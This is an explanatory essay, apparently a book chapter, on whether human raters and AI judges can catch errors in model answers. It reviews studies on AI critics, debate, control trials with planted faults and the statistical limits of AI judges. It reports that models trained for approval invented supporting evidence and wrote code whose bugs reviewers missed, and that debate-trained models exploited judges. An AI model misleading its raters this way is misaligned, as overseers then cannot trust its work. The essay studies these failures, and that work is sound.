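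The harm from an unnoticed error depends on how people use the answer. A baker who reads a false explanation of why dough has to rest, but lets it rest anyway, will still get good bread. People rarely act on limericks, so if readers like two models' limericks equally, any faults they missed matter little. The objection that raters miss errors applies to answers that people rely on.

Raters miss faults in such answers, as OpenAI's contractors did when they reviewed code with planted bugs. If raters missed faults at random, their votes would only understate the gap between two models. It would be worse if training on votes made the remaining faults harder to notice.

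### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models to win approval and had people judge the output before and after training. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five raters had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

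The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model based on Arena votes or one based on people's ratings of similar arguments. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model. Since students in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' wrong verdicts before training | After training |
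|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training in any of the three cases. In the second row, raters accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before and more than the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin.

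The trained models selected or invented evidence to support wrong answers. Readers can see flattery, but they can't tell an invented quotation from a real one just by reading it. The models' programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. A panel could therefore catch every familiar bug planted as an anchor and still miss most of the bugs that remain after training.

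These raters were in a hurry. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Raters with more time would probably have made fewer mistakes, although leaderboard visitors may be just as rushed. The figures show that a fairly ordinary training method can raise approval without raising correctness. But the models are long out of date, so we can't tell from them how often current training has this effect.

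*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one of the study's benchmarks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements).

### Giving raters an AI assistant

Raters who can't find a fault on their own may recognize it when an AI system points it out. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated AI critiques of the code, partly on whether the critiques mentioned the known bugs. OpenAI used the ratings to train a model called CriticGPT.

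Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims tended to find more real bugs but also report more false ones. OpenAI did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

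OpenAI also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers. The reviews still show that some answers with errors had entered the training data rated as flawless.

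What an AI assistant shows raters can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers gave separate groups of raters different kinds of help with these 280 sentences.

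| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than without assistance |

Showing raters evidence without a verdict was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy. When people judged the difficult sentences with this help and the AI judged the rest, combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked unaided. But the assisted raters took part later and came from the same pool, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a third round, with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output made them less accurate than raters with no help.

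Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found smaller gains on a broader set of questions. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and a majority vote of people got 49.9% right. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited how much people could add. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Xu and colleagues note that this surpasses the AI's own 37.7%, but the difference is less than one question in a test set of 122. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

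AI assistance can still be worth having. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review requests for court rulings against defendants who hadn't responded. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its correct advice helped more than the accepted mistakes hurt. This is a good result for a court that wants fewer errors overall, but less reassuring for a developer who wants people to find the errors that AI systems miss.

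Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading an argument. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one side. On a related point that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

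Debate worked less reliably with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models trained to debate learned to exploit the judge, so debate does not remove the original problem.

### Testing the rater and the assistant together

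In listening tests, anchors test a listener's equipment as well as the listener. An AI assistant is part of a rater's equipment, so control trials should test the rater and assistant together, and some should include mistakes by the assistant.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) ran a test of this kind. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI judge's scores and comments and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

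The experts' agreement ratings would distinguish a planted score from a correct AI score 77% of the time. That is close to the 75% that usually marks the discrimination limit, so the experts could only just reliably detect even two-point errors. The planted errors were probably easier to detect than average, because the researchers kept only those that someone could verify from the video. On the AI scores that the researchers hadn't changed, assistance reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. These figures may overstate the gain, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments.

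Raters of text and code would need four kinds of control trial:

| Answer | Assistant's comment | What a good rater does |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a planted fault | Points out the fault | Confirms it |
| Contains a planted fault | Misses the fault | Finds it anyway |
| Sound | Reports a fault that isn't there | Rejects the comment |
| Sound | Reports no fault | Accepts the answer |

Raters can become less vigilant even as the overall detection rate rises. Suppose raters working alone find 40% of planted faults, and their assistant finds 80%. When they work with it, they confirm 90% of the faults it points out but find only 20% of those it misses, because they search less carefully. Together they find 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of the faults, nearly twice as many as the raters found alone.

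The developer then trains a model on these raters' votes, and the model stops making most of the errors that the assistant can find. If the assistant catches only 20% of the remaining faults, raters using it will find 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. The raters would now do better alone if they could still find 40%. An experimenter who kept using the old control trials would still measure 76% and miss the change. The trials therefore need new faults, based on the current model's mistakes, whenever the model or the assistant changes.

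### How much expert work an AI judge can save

A cheaper option is to have an AI judge score every answer and experts check a sample. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, it passes 82% and the experts pass 75%. The judge's pass rate seems to be 7 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 answers is 73%. This corrects for the judge's average bias, but only as precisely as the sample measures it.

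Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on this method. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even the best correction can't reduce the required number of expert labels by more than half, however many AI verdicts the developer adds. The proof covers random samples and pass-or-fail scores. With unlimited AI verdicts, the number of expert labels falls at best to

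(1 − ρ²) × the number needed without a judge

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Under the stated condition, ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge gives the correct verdict on 90 of the 100, the judge makes 10 mistakes, as many as it is supposed to find. Its usefulness then depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's ten mistakes | ρ² | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
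|---|---|---|
| It passes all ten wrong answers | 0 | 1,000 |
| It passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones | 0.20 | 802 |
| It fails ten right answers | 0.44 | 556 |

In the first row, the judge passes everything. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time but doesn't show which answers are wrong. A judge with high agreement can also rank models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with the experts 85% of the time on every model, its uncorrected scores are certain to put two models in the right order only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

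A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right on every question the judge would get right, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as wrong, so the most accurate model receives the lowest score.

In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving in expert labels was often well below half. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. The limit is also looser when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. The proof applies to human judges too, so crowdworkers who know less than the model they judge can't save more than half of the experts' work either.

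Later work tries to correct for judges' errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, adjusts its estimate for how often a judge passes bad answers and fails good ones. But all such corrections depend on the quality of the labels they treat as true. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that an AI judge that repeats human errors will agree with the humans, so a test based on human labels can't expose those errors. In its simulations, when only the humans had a bias, improving the AI judge made it agree with them less and made it more likely to fail the test.

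### References that come from checking

Some references don't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer can run a program, have software check each step of a proof, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show what happens when such a reference disagrees with the experts. They collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with answers that an agent could hardly guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and calculation tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

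The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

If the original solutions had been the hidden references in a rating test, a rater who correctly preferred Astra's answer would have failed the control trial. Codec testers don't face this risk because the original recording is correct by definition. Experimenters who use expert answers as references should therefore check an answer before excluding a rater who disagreed with it.

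Checking only the disputed answers introduces a bias, because corrections can only raise the model's score. A wrong answer that matches a wrong solution will stay marked as right. This is unlikely to happen by chance with the numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval*, but it could happen if the expert and the model used the same mistaken formula. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would help rule this out.

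Every kind of check also leaves something unchecked.

| Task | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof-checking software | Whether the formal statement means what the user asked |
| Program | Running it on test inputs | Inputs that nobody tested, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Calculation | Comparing the result with a known value | Errors in the argument that don't change the result |
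| Forecast | Waiting for the outcome | Whether a correct forecast was skill or luck |

The program that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests is an example of the second row. Their benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, and many approved programs failed some of them. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes the point in the third row, that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid.

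### Tasks without a check

Fiction, jokes and visual design are mostly meant to affect an audience, so it matters less that they have no correct result to compare with. If the intended readers like two models' stories equally well, that comes close to success in the codec engineers' sense.

In harder cases, an answer can be wrong but nobody can find out in time. A patient who follows advice to have an operation never sees how she would have done without it. A company that enters a new market can't compare the result with having stayed out. Chandra and colleagues describe a similar problem in physics, where researchers have to choose a question worth studying long before there is a calculation to check. They believe current agents have poor taste in research questions, but acknowledge they can't quantify this.

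Oversight of AI systems has the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues note that subtle deception and the long-term consequences of an AI system's actions lack clear, verifiable answers. Even on deception tests with known answers, dividing the work into smaller questions for people and AI did not improve accuracy, perhaps because those questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

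Developers can still check parts of such answers. For the patient deciding about an operation, a doctor can confirm the quoted complication rates and look for missing risks. How much weight the advice should give those risks for this patient is a matter of judgement, so two doctors who agree on every fact may still vote for different answers.
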